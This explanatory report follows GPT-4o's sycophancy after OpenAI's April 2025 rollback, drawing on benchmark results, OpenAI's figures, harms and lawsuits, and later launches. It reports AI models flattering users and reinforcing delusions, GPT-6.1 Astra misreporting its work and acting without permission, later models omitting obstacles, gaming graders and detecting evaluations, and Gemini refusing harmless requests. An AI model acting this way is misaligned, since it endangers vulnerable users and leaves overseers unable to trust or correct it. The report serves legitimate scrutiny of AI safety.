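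On 8 May 2025, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who had led the company's tests for dangerous capabilities, published a post titled *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* He thought OpenAI should have had sycophancy tests and wondered what they would have shown. Other researchers have since measured the model's sycophancy in several ways, but OpenAI used the name GPT-4o for many versions, and some of the best-known scores are for a version older than both GG and HH.

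### Scores for an older GPT-4o

The ELEPHANT benchmark, which looks at validation and framing in personal advice, can't show whether the restored model was better than the withdrawn one. The final paper, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), specifies that it tested the GPT-4o release of 20 November 2024, so its scores describe the model before the two updates Altman complained about. Readers of an early account, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), could easily have taken the results as a verdict on the restored model. That paper came out in May 2025, cited the rollback as an example of what happens without such tests, and ranked GPT-4o among the most sycophantic of eight models.

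The benchmark compares models with people. A judge model marks each reply 1 if it shows a given behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is:

score = average over all prompts of (model's mark − human's mark)

A score of 0 means the model behaves this way as often as people do, and 0.5 means 50 percentage points more often. The judge was a version of GPT-4o. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators at least 83 per cent of the time, and other judge models gave similar scores.

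GPT-4o scored 0.76 for validation and 0.87 for indirectness (hedging instead of giving clear guidance) on 2,000 Reddit posts by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. One poster had deceived their girlfriend by pretending to be broke and unemployed. GPT-4o replied that the poster was not at fault and seemed to have "a genuine desire to understand" the relationship.

A lenient moral code could explain some of those answers, so Cheng and colleagues also tested 1,591 disputes from both sides. They took posts whose writers the forum had judged not at fault and had a model rewrite each one from the other party's point of view. A lenient but consistent adviser would still clear only one party. GPT-4o cleared both in 40 per cent of cases, compared with an average of 48 per cent for the 11 models in the study.

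GPT-4o was therefore validating people who were in the wrong five months before the April update. Restoring the previous version could have removed that tendency only if the January or March update had already removed it, and Altman's complaint suggests that the March update made it stronger.

The same study's tests of prompting are relevant to the system prompt that OpenAI kept after the rollback. When the researchers told models to be less validating or less indirect, the replies dropped all reassurance, even where it was appropriate. After they added "when it is appropriate to do so", GPT-4o's indirectness score on the at-fault posts fell from 0.87 to 0.06, but its validation score rose from 0.76 to 0.92. The model applied the instruction almost everywhere or almost nowhere, depending on the behaviour. OpenAI's wording was different and was in the system prompt, so it may have worked better.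 But these results are a reason not to assume that the revised prompt offset the sycophancy that GG's training had left in place.

*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026), a later study of delusions, has the same problem with versions. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London had five models talk with an invented user who showed symptoms of psychosis. The technology news site 404 Media reports that the GPT-4o they tested predated the highly sycophantic version. The paper concludes that short tests can underestimate the danger of some models and miss improvements that appear in others only as a conversation goes on. ELEPHANT scores one reply at a time, so it would miss both effects.

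### Tests after the rollback

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in June and July 2025. OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4o in its 27 August report as one of the models powering ChatGPT at the time, which suggests that Anthropic tested GG. But Anthropic reached the models through OpenAI's API, which offered several versions of GPT-4o, and the published descriptions don't specify which one it used.

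Anthropic's half of the exercise covered sycophancy. According to an unofficial summary, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, agents built on Claude generated thousands of simulated conversations. An investigator agent also ran 50 longer audits of each model, of about 100 turns each. All the models showed some sycophancy. In the most worrying cases, a model at first resisted a simulated user's delusion and later endorsed it. This happened most often with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

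If the GPT-4o in these tests was GG, then the restored model was not among the two worst, which is mildly encouraging. But the summary gives no sycophancy score for GPT-4o, and Claude models did much of the scoring. OpenAI also warned that the tests used deliberately difficult situations and did not directly represent how the models misbehave in real use.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, the audit of conversations that can feed a delusion, came closer to what ChatGPT users experienced. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues at Princeton compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 both in ChatGPT itself and through the API. They wrote 14 opening messages about conspiracy theories, manic or psychotic ideas and pseudoscience. Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, played the user for 20 turns, and research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand. Two assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, including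 overt praise and reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back.

In ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, after weighting for severity. The GPT-4o in this comparison was probably GG, because OpenAI's release notes list no new GPT-4o weights between the rollback and GPT-5's launch. The factor of three is a rough estimate, because each model had only 14 conversations in ChatGPT and the two graders' overall scores correlated at 0.52.

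GPT-4o also referred users to outside help most often at the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5's referrals increased until near the end of the conversation. A test of only the first few replies would have made GPT-4o look more careful than GPT-5.

The audit also found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, and that it referred users to help 40 times as often in ChatGPT. ChatGPT adds a system prompt and may add safety filters, so the revised prompt may have been restraining the model. But GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in ChatGPT than through the API, so ChatGPT's additions do not reliably improve a model's behaviour. One API model's behaviour also reversed completely within two months, which makes any single comparison less certain.

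The difference between ChatGPT and the API extends beyond delusions. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared several models' chat interfaces with their default APIs, using 1,000 of ELEPHANT's at-fault posts and 1,000 of its two-sided disputes, and found that the results differed. ELEPHANT's original scores for GPT-4o therefore may not reflect how even the November 2024 version behaved in ChatGPT.

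### OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o and GPT-5

OpenAI published its most informative numbers about the restored model on 7 August 2025, when it released the model's replacement, GPT-5. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI wrote that system prompts have a limited effect and that for GPT-5 it had changed the training instead. It scored the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real ChatGPT traffic and used the score as a reward signal.

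The card compares GPT-4o with two versions of GPT-5, a fast one called gpt-5-main and a slower one, gpt-5-thinking, that reasons before it answers:

| Measurement | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score on fixed prompts (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| Sycophantic replies to free users in early A/B tests | Baseline | 69% fewer | Not reported |
| Sycophantic replies to paying users in early A/B tests | Baseline | 75% fewer | Not reported |

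The "most recent GPT-4o model" that OpenAI used for these comparisons was probably GG. If so, 0.145 is the company's only published sycophancy score for the model it restored. The card has no score for HH, so it doesn't show whether the rollback achieved very little by this measure (if HH would have scored 0.16 on the same prompts, for example) or removed most of the problem (if it would have scored 0.5).

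In the A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies 69 to 75 per cent less often than GPT-4o, which means that GPT-4o gave them roughly three to four times as often. GPT-4o was presumably running with the revised system prompt by then, so even with the older weights and the new instructions it was still much more sycophantic than the newly trained model. The comparison can't separate the effects of prompting and training, because GPT-5 had its own system prompt and differed from GPT-4o in many other ways.

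OpenAI reported only the relative change. A fall of 69 per cent could take sycophantic replies from 4 per cent to about 1.2 per cent, or from 0.4 per cent to about 0.12 per cent, and they would be ten times as common in the first case. The results on the fixed prompts don't show how often users got such replies, because OpenAI chose prompts that could draw out a bad reply.

Training and testing GPT-5 with similar scores is also risky. If OpenAI's grader detected compliments but missed calm endorsements of bad plans, GPT-5 could learn to avoid compliments and do well on the test without giving better advice. OpenAI doesn't specify in the card whether it used the same grader for training and testing.

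ELEPHANT offers an independent check, although it tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The last row of this table gives the share of disputes in which the model cleared both sides. The other rows give the difference from the human rate, except the row for unsupported assumptions, which gives the difference from an assumed rate of 50 per cent.

| What the researchers measured | GPT-4o, November 2024 | GPT-5 |
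|---|---|---|
| Validation of at-fault posters | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Indirectness with at-fault posters | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Accepting at-fault posters' framing | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Accepting unsupported assumptions | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Clearing both sides of a dispute | 0.40 | 0.22 |

GPT-5 was more direct, reassured people less and took sides more consistently, but it was worse at questioning the way users described their situations. Given statements such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", GPT-5 accepted the assumption 95 per cent of the time, the highest rate among the 11 models, compared with 84 per cent for GPT-4o. Both figures are the table's score plus the baseline of 50 per cent. Cheng and colleagues concluded that GPT-5 was still highly sycophantic overall.

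This is close to the pattern Adler had worried about, where obvious sycophancy decreases but a less obvious form remains. It doesn't prove that OpenAI's training caused the shift, since the two models differ in many other ways. It also doesn't contradict the system card, because OpenAI and the ELEPHANT team measured different things.

Other outside tests also favoured GPT-5. The researcher Sam Paech released Spiral-Bench in summer 2025. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes the test as 30 simulated conversations of 20 turns each with a trusting, easily influenced user. In its first results, GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o and more willing to push back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October, psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health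 problems but unable to detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory that had studied heavy users with OpenAI also found a significant improvement in simulated crises. GPT-5 still did poorly when users described feeling addicted to a chatbot.

None of these tests included HH. They show that GPT-4o, in either the version OpenAI restored or a closely related one, was still clearly more sycophantic than a model the company trained a few months later to reduce sycophancy.

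### Harms before and after the April update

The Times investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases don't establish that ChatGPT caused the crises. They also can't show how common such crises were, because the reporters had no way to search everyone's conversations.

By late November 2025, OpenAI also faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The families' claims about what caused the deaths are allegations. After the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued in August, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. OpenAI was referring to ChatGPT's safeguards in general and did not single out the April update.

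Some of these cases began before OpenAI started releasing HH on 24 April, so HH cannot have been their origin. Raine began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and died in April. The emails to Altman from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing cosmic secrets to them also arrived in March.

GG does not obviously explain these early cases either. It came out only on 27 March, so most of that month's cases must have involved an earlier version of GPT-4o, probably the one from January. The restored model could have contributed to later cases, but the problem was older than both of the updates Altman criticised.

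In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, published in May 2025, Mowshowitz discussed a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. He wrote that HH had made things "way worse" but that the pattern was not new. He also wanted to know how often it happened, which nobody outside OpenAI could find out.

OpenAI had some evidence of its own before HH. The study of heavy users, which linked the heaviest use to the worst outcomes, went online in March. It gave the researchers the idea of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. But they weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and three employees said that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI dropped the idea and returned to it only months later, after reports that some users had suffered badly.

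After the rollback, GG was also the default for roughly 100 days, until GPT-5 replaced it, while HH had been in use for only about four. If, for illustration, GG caused a tenth as much harm per day as HH, it would still have caused two and a half times as much in total over those periods. The Times describes people returning to ChatGPT for many hours a day through the spring and summer, and most of that period fell after the rollback.

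In two of the nearly 50 cases the article reports, ChatGPT told a young mother in Maine that she could talk to spirits and an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation. The article doesn't date each conversation, so outsiders can't sort the cases by version of GPT-4o. Someone whose delusion began under one version may also have kept talking to the next.

Estimates of how many people were at risk vary widely. Altman wrote that there could be serious problems for "a very small percentage" of users in fragile mental states. Mental health professionals told the Times that this might understate the danger, since studies suggest that 5 to 15 per cent of people are prone to delusional thinking. The two claims are closer than they sound, because many more people are prone to delusional thinking than have a crisis.

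OpenAI later counted signs of distress in a sample of conversations from after GPT-5's release. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, and possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15 per cent. Many of these people would have had such symptoms anyway. The company published no comparable figures for the weeks when HH or GG was the default, so the counts can't show whether either version made these signs more common.

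### What the rollback repaired

The rollback removed whatever the April training had added, including HH's more extravagant praise. This was an improvement, though nobody outside OpenAI can measure its size.

But restoring GG could not make ChatGPT better than GG had been in March. It kept the flattery that users had complained about before HH and the tendency to reassure people who were in the wrong, which ELEPHANT measured in an even older version. The revised prompt may have reduced the flattery, but the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 in OpenAI's A/B tests suggests that a good deal remained.

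Public complaints were a poor guide to how much sycophancy remained after the rollback. The vocal users who had hated HH had less to object to once it was gone, and people who believed that ChatGPT had recognised their genius had no reason to complain about a model that still had the older behaviour.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It gave users no warning, Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. He also writes that many people found the new model's personality off-putting. Some told OpenAI that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend.

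OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. It later explained that some had needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) adds that some people had become attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style.

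Users' attachment to GPT-4o doesn't show whether it was good or bad for them. Warmth can help a person who wants company or encouragement with their writing, and a model can be warm without endorsing false beliefs. But the protests made it commercially harder for OpenAI to reduce sycophancy, because users who miss a friendly model and users who miss a flattering one may ask for it back in the same words.

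OpenAI tried to make GPT-5 friendlier without making it more sycophantic. It promised "small, genuine touches" such as "Good question" and "Great start", and no flattery, in an announcement that a user quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a discussion on the company's forum. OpenAI wrote that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but gave no figures. The user complained that "Great question!" now appeared in replies where it hadn't before. A compliment given to every question is unearned, though far less serious than telling someone that a delusion is true.

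The commercial pressure continued into the autumn. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily active users by the end of the year. That month, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company moved towards giving users more control over the chatbot's personality.

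On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It credited feedback from GPT-4o's users with shaping GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendly style and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers and most free users could not have chosen it. If ChatGPT had 800 million users, 0.1 per cent would still be 800,000 people.

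*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT as scheduled on 13 February 2026, nine and a half months after the rollback, and kept it available to developers through the API.

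## What OpenAI promised and what it has done since

OpenAI made its promises on 2 May 2025, in the same post that explained the failure. OpenAI conceded there that launching HH over its testers' doubts had been "the wrong call", and it listed changes to how it would approve, test and announce new versions. Willison called them sensible precautions. Some apply to every launch, while others leave the company a lot of room:

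| Promise | How firm it was | Public record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve model behaviour explicitly | At each launch | Cannot be checked |
| Let behaviour problems block a launch | Even if nobody can measure them well and A/B tests look good | Partly kept |
| Run an opt-in "alpha" test with volunteers | "In some cases" | Cannot be checked |
| Give hands-on testing more weight | No rule for how much | Cannot be checked |
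| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | "Quickly", with no measure of success | Partly kept |
| Test adherence to the Model Spec | In areas not already covered, with no list of them | Partly kept |
| Announce updates and their known limitations | Every ChatGPT update, "subtle" or not | Mostly kept for new models, unclear for small changes |

OpenAI also wrote that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, the promise that most directly addressed what had gone wrong in April.

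OpenAI may still have kept the promises that outsiders can't check. It decides internally who approves a launch and how much testers' opinions count, so it could have changed both without leaving public evidence.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

The promise to block launches had its clearest public test in September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, early that month and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. People expected the new version to be a major improvement, especially in handling tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had called off the release.

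Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke to the newspaper about the decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) describes two faults. The model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one for each fault.

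Seventeen months after HH came out, a deception test helped to stop OpenAI's next top model weeks before its planned launch. This was a real change, because OpenAI had used its deception tests mostly to track progress when it released HH. Deception was one of the four behaviour problems that OpenAI had named in May 2025 as grounds for blocking a launch, along with hallucination, reliability and personality. Sycophancy was not among the reasons for stopping the new model.

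The harder part of the promise remains untested. With HH, the measurements looked good but the testers were uneasy, and OpenAI promised to side with the testers if that happened again. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the measurements were bad, so a company that trusted only its metrics could have made the same decision. Still, Pearl reports that the model was less lazy, meaning less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within what the user has authorised, and OpenAI gave more weight to the loss in the second than to the gain in the first.

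OpenAI also had strong commercial reasons to hold this model back. Pearl recalls an AI agent that deleted a Meta researcher's entire inbox without permission, and customers will notice and complain if something like that happens to them. Flattery, by contrast, probably helped HH win the April A/B test. Refusing to release a model that users like would be a harder test of the promise.

The cancellation seems to have done OpenAI little harm. The company released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model from the same generation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* advertises it as nearly matching GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, so customers expecting an October model waited roughly two to seven weeks longer.

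GPT-6.2 makes it harder to work out what OpenAI's standard is. According to the company's safety highlights, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That resembles one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, yet OpenAI released both models. They may have regressed less, or OpenAI may have accepted this fault because they asked for permission more reliably. Outsiders can't tell which without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores and the limit OpenAI applied, and neither seems to be public.

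OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section called "Blocker Deception". "Blocker" here presumably means an obstacle in the model's task, not a reason to block a launch.

OpenAI can also respond to a bad result by fixing the model. It found that the GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak, that is, to get around their safety training with a specially designed prompt. Before releasing the models, it adjusted which high-risk requests they would refuse. Mowshowitz thinks this partly solved the problem.

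If OpenAI had had a sycophancy test, comparing the new model with its predecessor, as it did for GPT-6.1 Astra, would have been a good way to catch HH. But this method can miss gradual change. If each of five releases were a fifth more sycophantic than the one before, each increase might look tolerable, yet the last model would be about two and a half times as sycophantic as the original. Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates suggests that something like this had begun in spring 2025.

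An earlier delay is weaker evidence of reform. In August 2026, OpenAI expanded its safety testing of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's safety review already included tests for dangerous capabilities before the April 2025 update, so the company could have made that decision under its old rules.

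OpenAI later went beyond its 2025 promises, which concerned only launches to users. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment evaluations that a model must pass before staff can use it widely as a coding agent, though a model that flatters people could still pass them. OpenAI introduced this requirement because of Astra's hacking abilities, after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had exposed weaknesses in its controls.

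### Whether the testers have a veto

Mowshowitz criticised the reforms within days of OpenAI's May 2025 post. He argued that the company tests for particular failures rather than for worrying behaviour in general, so a new sycophancy test would leave it exposed to the next kind of failure. He wanted OpenAI to hold a large brainstorming session about possible failures, then write tests for those and for everything in the Model Spec.

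He cared about the people doing the vibe checks because no list of tests will be complete. If they think something is off, he argued, OpenAI should at least hold the launch until it finds out why. He would go further and give the testers a veto, so that the company would have to persuade them before releasing the model.

Mowshowitz complained that he saw no specific commitment from OpenAI not to make the same wrong call again. The best reply to this criticism is OpenAI's promise to block launches on "qualitative signals" even when A/B tests look good, which Mowshowitz quoted and accepted as at least a form of veto.

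OpenAI's promise is a weaker form of the rule Mowshowitz proposed. If most testers found a new version slightly off but couldn't explain why, his rule would stop the launch until somebody could. OpenAI promised only that the people in charge would weigh the testers' impression against the other evidence, and they could still decide that it wasn't serious enough to stop the launch. OpenAI did not name anyone who could stop a launch against their wishes.

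Testers with a full veto might delay good models, because many sound models feel odd at first, as Lambert pointed out about HH. Requiring an explanation first would delay fewer of them.

There seems to be no public case of OpenAI holding back a model that scored well on its metrics but that its testers disliked. Such a case could easily stay private, since the company has no reason to announce dropping a version nobody was expecting.

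The GPT-6.2 launch shows that OpenAI will release a model with a personality it isn't satisfied with. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Altman's announcement, in which he admitted that there was "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with" and promised to prioritise this in later releases. OpenAI had listed personality as a possible reason to block a launch, but not every personality problem has to block one. A model that is tiresome to work with is also less dangerous than one that encourages people to stop taking their medication.

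Mowshowitz also found GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. If he is right, the model has a fault related to HH's, because it may have learned to get high scores from the programs that grade its work, much as HH had learned to please users.

OpenAI proposed an alpha phase in which volunteers would try a new version before launch and give the company direct feedback, which could be more informative than a thumbs-up. One user called the April release "very yes-man like" on the day the rollout finished, so a modest group of volunteers might well have caught the problem. Mowshowitz objected that an alpha release is, for many purposes, a release, and that OpenAI should not give volunteers a version it wouldn't otherwise be prepared to launch.

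There seems to be no public record of which ChatGPT updates, if any, went through such a phase. OpenAI promised it only "in some cases", so skipping it for a particular model would not break the promise.

### Better tests, but few figures for sycophancy

OpenAI has expanded its offline evaluations since April 2025, particularly for conversations in which bad advice can do serious harm. At the time of the rollback, the company was studying emotional reliance but had not made that work part of its release process. It had done so by October 2025, as OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows. The addendum covers a 3 October update to ChatGPT's default model and includes safety evaluations for emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI worked on the update with more than 170 mental health experts and reported a 65 to 80 per cent reduction in replies that fell short of its desired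 behaviour.

Tests in this area had concentrated on emergencies, but many of HH's worst answers came in less extreme conversations. In September 2026, OpenAI published a benchmark that covers more ordinary situations, such as a difficult relationship or everyday stress. According to *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), more than 80 licensed experts helped develop it, and outsiders can use it too.

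The GPT-6 Astra card also describes tests that are more realistic than a fixed list of invented questions. OpenAI based some on users' real, difficult conversations with its models, and in others a simulated user puts pressure on the model. OpenAI also ran a simulation for coding agents based on more than 54,000 internal tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in it as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. A similar simulation using ordinary ChatGPT conversations would be a good way to look for flattery.

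There is less public information on sycophancy itself. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it kept its promise to test for sycophancy, reporting scores on fixed prompts and a comparison from its A/B tests. But in the GPT-6 Astra card, the titles of the sections on safety, health, hallucinations and alignment don't mention sycophancy. The headings on health, hallucinations and deception in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, don't mention it either.

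OpenAI may still run sycophancy tests before each launch. It promised to run the tests but did not promise to publish the results, which it could keep private or report within a broader measure. But outsiders can no longer follow the score from one model to the next. The latest public sycophancy figures from OpenAI appear to be for GPT-5. They are 16 months old and describe a model the company has since replaced several times.

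Measurements from outside OpenAI provide only some of the missing information. The accuracy prompt in *FIGS* made GPT-6 Astra less sycophantic, so the model must have shown some sycophancy without it, but that doesn't show whether it is more or less sycophantic than GPT-5.

Less formal evidence is mixed. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users find the flattery as bad as ever, although the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise. Neither the tests nor the complaints are enough to settle the matter. Researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M found that chatbots may reject an absurd claim at first but give in after a user repeats it over several turns. TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) reports that the university noted AI companies had made substantial changes since the study.

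Better tests also become less useful if a model can detect them. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. A prompt that asks for praise of a terrible business plan looks like a test, and a model might criticise that plan but still flatter users whose plans are merely weak. This is one reason to keep the hands-on testing, although a model may also detect professional testers. Measurements from ordinary use, like those OpenAI reported for GPT-5, are harder to detect.

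### The "new" figures of October 2026

In October 2026, press reports suggested that OpenAI had made further progress. *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article published by PCWPlus on 11 October, said that ChatGPT would soon stop being a yes-man, citing the American technology site Digital Trends.

The article repeats the GPT-5 results that OpenAI published in August 2025, including the falls of 69 and 75 per cent from its A/B tests. It also presents GPT-4o's score of 0.145, on prompts chosen to draw out sycophancy, as 14.5 per cent of replies.

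PCWPlus attributes the numbers to GPT-5, so a careful reader could work out how old they are. But its headline and opening present them as part of a current change, and it cites no newer measurement. The article also describes continuing research on emotional reliance and mental distress. MentalHealthBench confirms that this research exists, but the research doesn't provide a sycophancy score for GPT-6.

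### Testing against a Model Spec that changed

After the rollback, Adler hoped OpenAI would write an evaluation for every goal in the Model Spec. OpenAI had said only that it already had extensive tests in areas such as privacy and the instruction hierarchy, which determines whose instructions take priority, and that it was working on areas it had not yet covered.

OpenAI has followed through on how its models treat teenagers. The Model Spec sets out how models should behave with users under 18, and the GPT-6 Astra card reports tests of that behaviour in six categories, including emotional reliance. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. There seems to be no similar published test for "Don't be sycophantic", the section of the Model Spec that HH violated.

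On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a reorganised version of the document, built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means that a model should, within OpenAI's limits, serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of that. The company retired much of the detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need to use judgement where instructions don't cover a situation.

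These values give a model good reasons not to flatter. Someone who asks for an opinion on a business plan may hope for praise, but they presumably also want the business to succeed, and an honest warning helps more with that. However, a careless reading of "faithfulness" and "care" could also justify reassurance. A model has to work out what the user values, and HH's training had pushed it to judge this poorly.

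Broad values are also harder to test than specific examples. With the April 2025 version, a grader could check whether the model had mentioned that a haiku departed from the 5-7-5 pattern. A grader given only "care" and "honesty" must decide how much encouragement is too much, and researchers disagree about that. OpenAI can still write precise tests based on the new values, but it will have to make more of these judgements itself.

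### What OpenAI tells users about updates

In his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert called the April update OpenAI's least transparent release in a while. OpenAI admitted that its release notes had included too little detail, and promised to announce even subtle changes and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's announcements of new models are now much fuller. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI acknowledged that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and it later corrected mistaken health scores and recorded the correction in a change log. For GPT-6.2, it listed among the main findings that the model omitted obstacles more often. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* includes a section on safety and alignment alongside the promotional material. OpenAI also published a separate safety document for the October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and Luna, whereas it had considered the April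 2025 update too minor for one.

OpenAI sometimes publishes safety details well after a release. It deployed its mental health update on 3 October 2025 but didn't publish the safety evaluations until 27 October, more than three weeks later. That delay was much longer than the roughly four days that HH, the April update, was in use.

Changes to the system prompt are the hardest for outsiders to follow. OpenAI did not promise to announce subtle changes until five days after the prompt edit of 27 April, and it never added that edit to its release log.

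## When other AI companies patched, paused or withdrew

Other AI products have misbehaved in public, and their makers' responses have ranged from a new line in the system prompt to six months without the faulty feature. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, list what a developer can do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. Their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sorts the options into five groups:

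- restrictions on particular users, such as blocking an account
- limits on how often people can use the model
- limits on what the model can do, such as filtering its output or resetting long sessions
- bans on particular uses, such as high-stakes ones
- shutdown, which can mean anything from taking the model off the market to destroying it.

OpenAI's Sunday prompt change comes closest to the third group, although the list has no entry for editing a system prompt. The rollback belongs in the fifth, because OpenAI withdrew HH, the April update, from every user. It was a mild form of shutdown, since ChatGPT kept running on GG, the March version. O'Brien and colleagues say a developer can also withdraw earlier versions if it is unclear whether reverting to them would solve the problem. OpenAI did not withdraw GG, although Altman had criticised it too.

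The framework is meant for catastrophic risks, but O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to shut down models over lesser harms too. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic posts, and Meta withdrew its language model Galactica after three days because it invented facts. Few products depended on either model by then, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be more hesitant to withdraw models that many products depend on. HH was also easy to withdraw because it was about four days old and not yet available through the API, so removing it didn't break any developer's software.

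### The incidents compared

| Incident | Fault | Cause, according to the company | First response | Later response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini, February 2024 | Historically inaccurate images of people | Tuning | Promised a fix | Switched off images of people, then restored them with a new model | A few days to the pause, about six months to the return |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, April 2025 | Flattery and endorsement of bad ideas | Training | Edited the system prompt | Restored the previous version | Less than a day |
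| xAI's Grok, May 2025 | Talk of "white genocide" in replies to unrelated questions | Unauthorised prompt change | Restored the earlier prompt | Published its prompts and promised tighter review | About a day |
| xAI's Grok, July 2025 | Antisemitic posts and praise for Hitler | Old instructions that a code update had added | Deleted posts and switched off Grok's replies on X | Removed the instructions, retested Grok and brought it back | About four days at most |
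| OpenAI's GPT-5 series, 2025–26 | Constant mentions of goblins | A reward signal | Measured the habit | Changed the training and added a prompt instruction | At least four months |

Google's Gemini chatbot had offered image generation for three weeks when the inaccurate pictures went viral. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google senior vice president Raghavan explains that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* notes that Google first promised to fix the feature and then paused it. The pause covered only images of people and began on the Thursday of the week the images spread, according to Fox Business'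 *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

Those images returned about six months later with a new image model, Imagen 3. Google's *New in Gemini* describes a gradual release that began with paying customers writing in English, after technical improvements, better evaluation sets and more red teaming. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had also told staff in a memo to expect "improved launch processes" (NPR, carried by Michigan Public, 2024), so Google was changing how it approved products as well as repairing this one.

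### Grok's two failures in 2025

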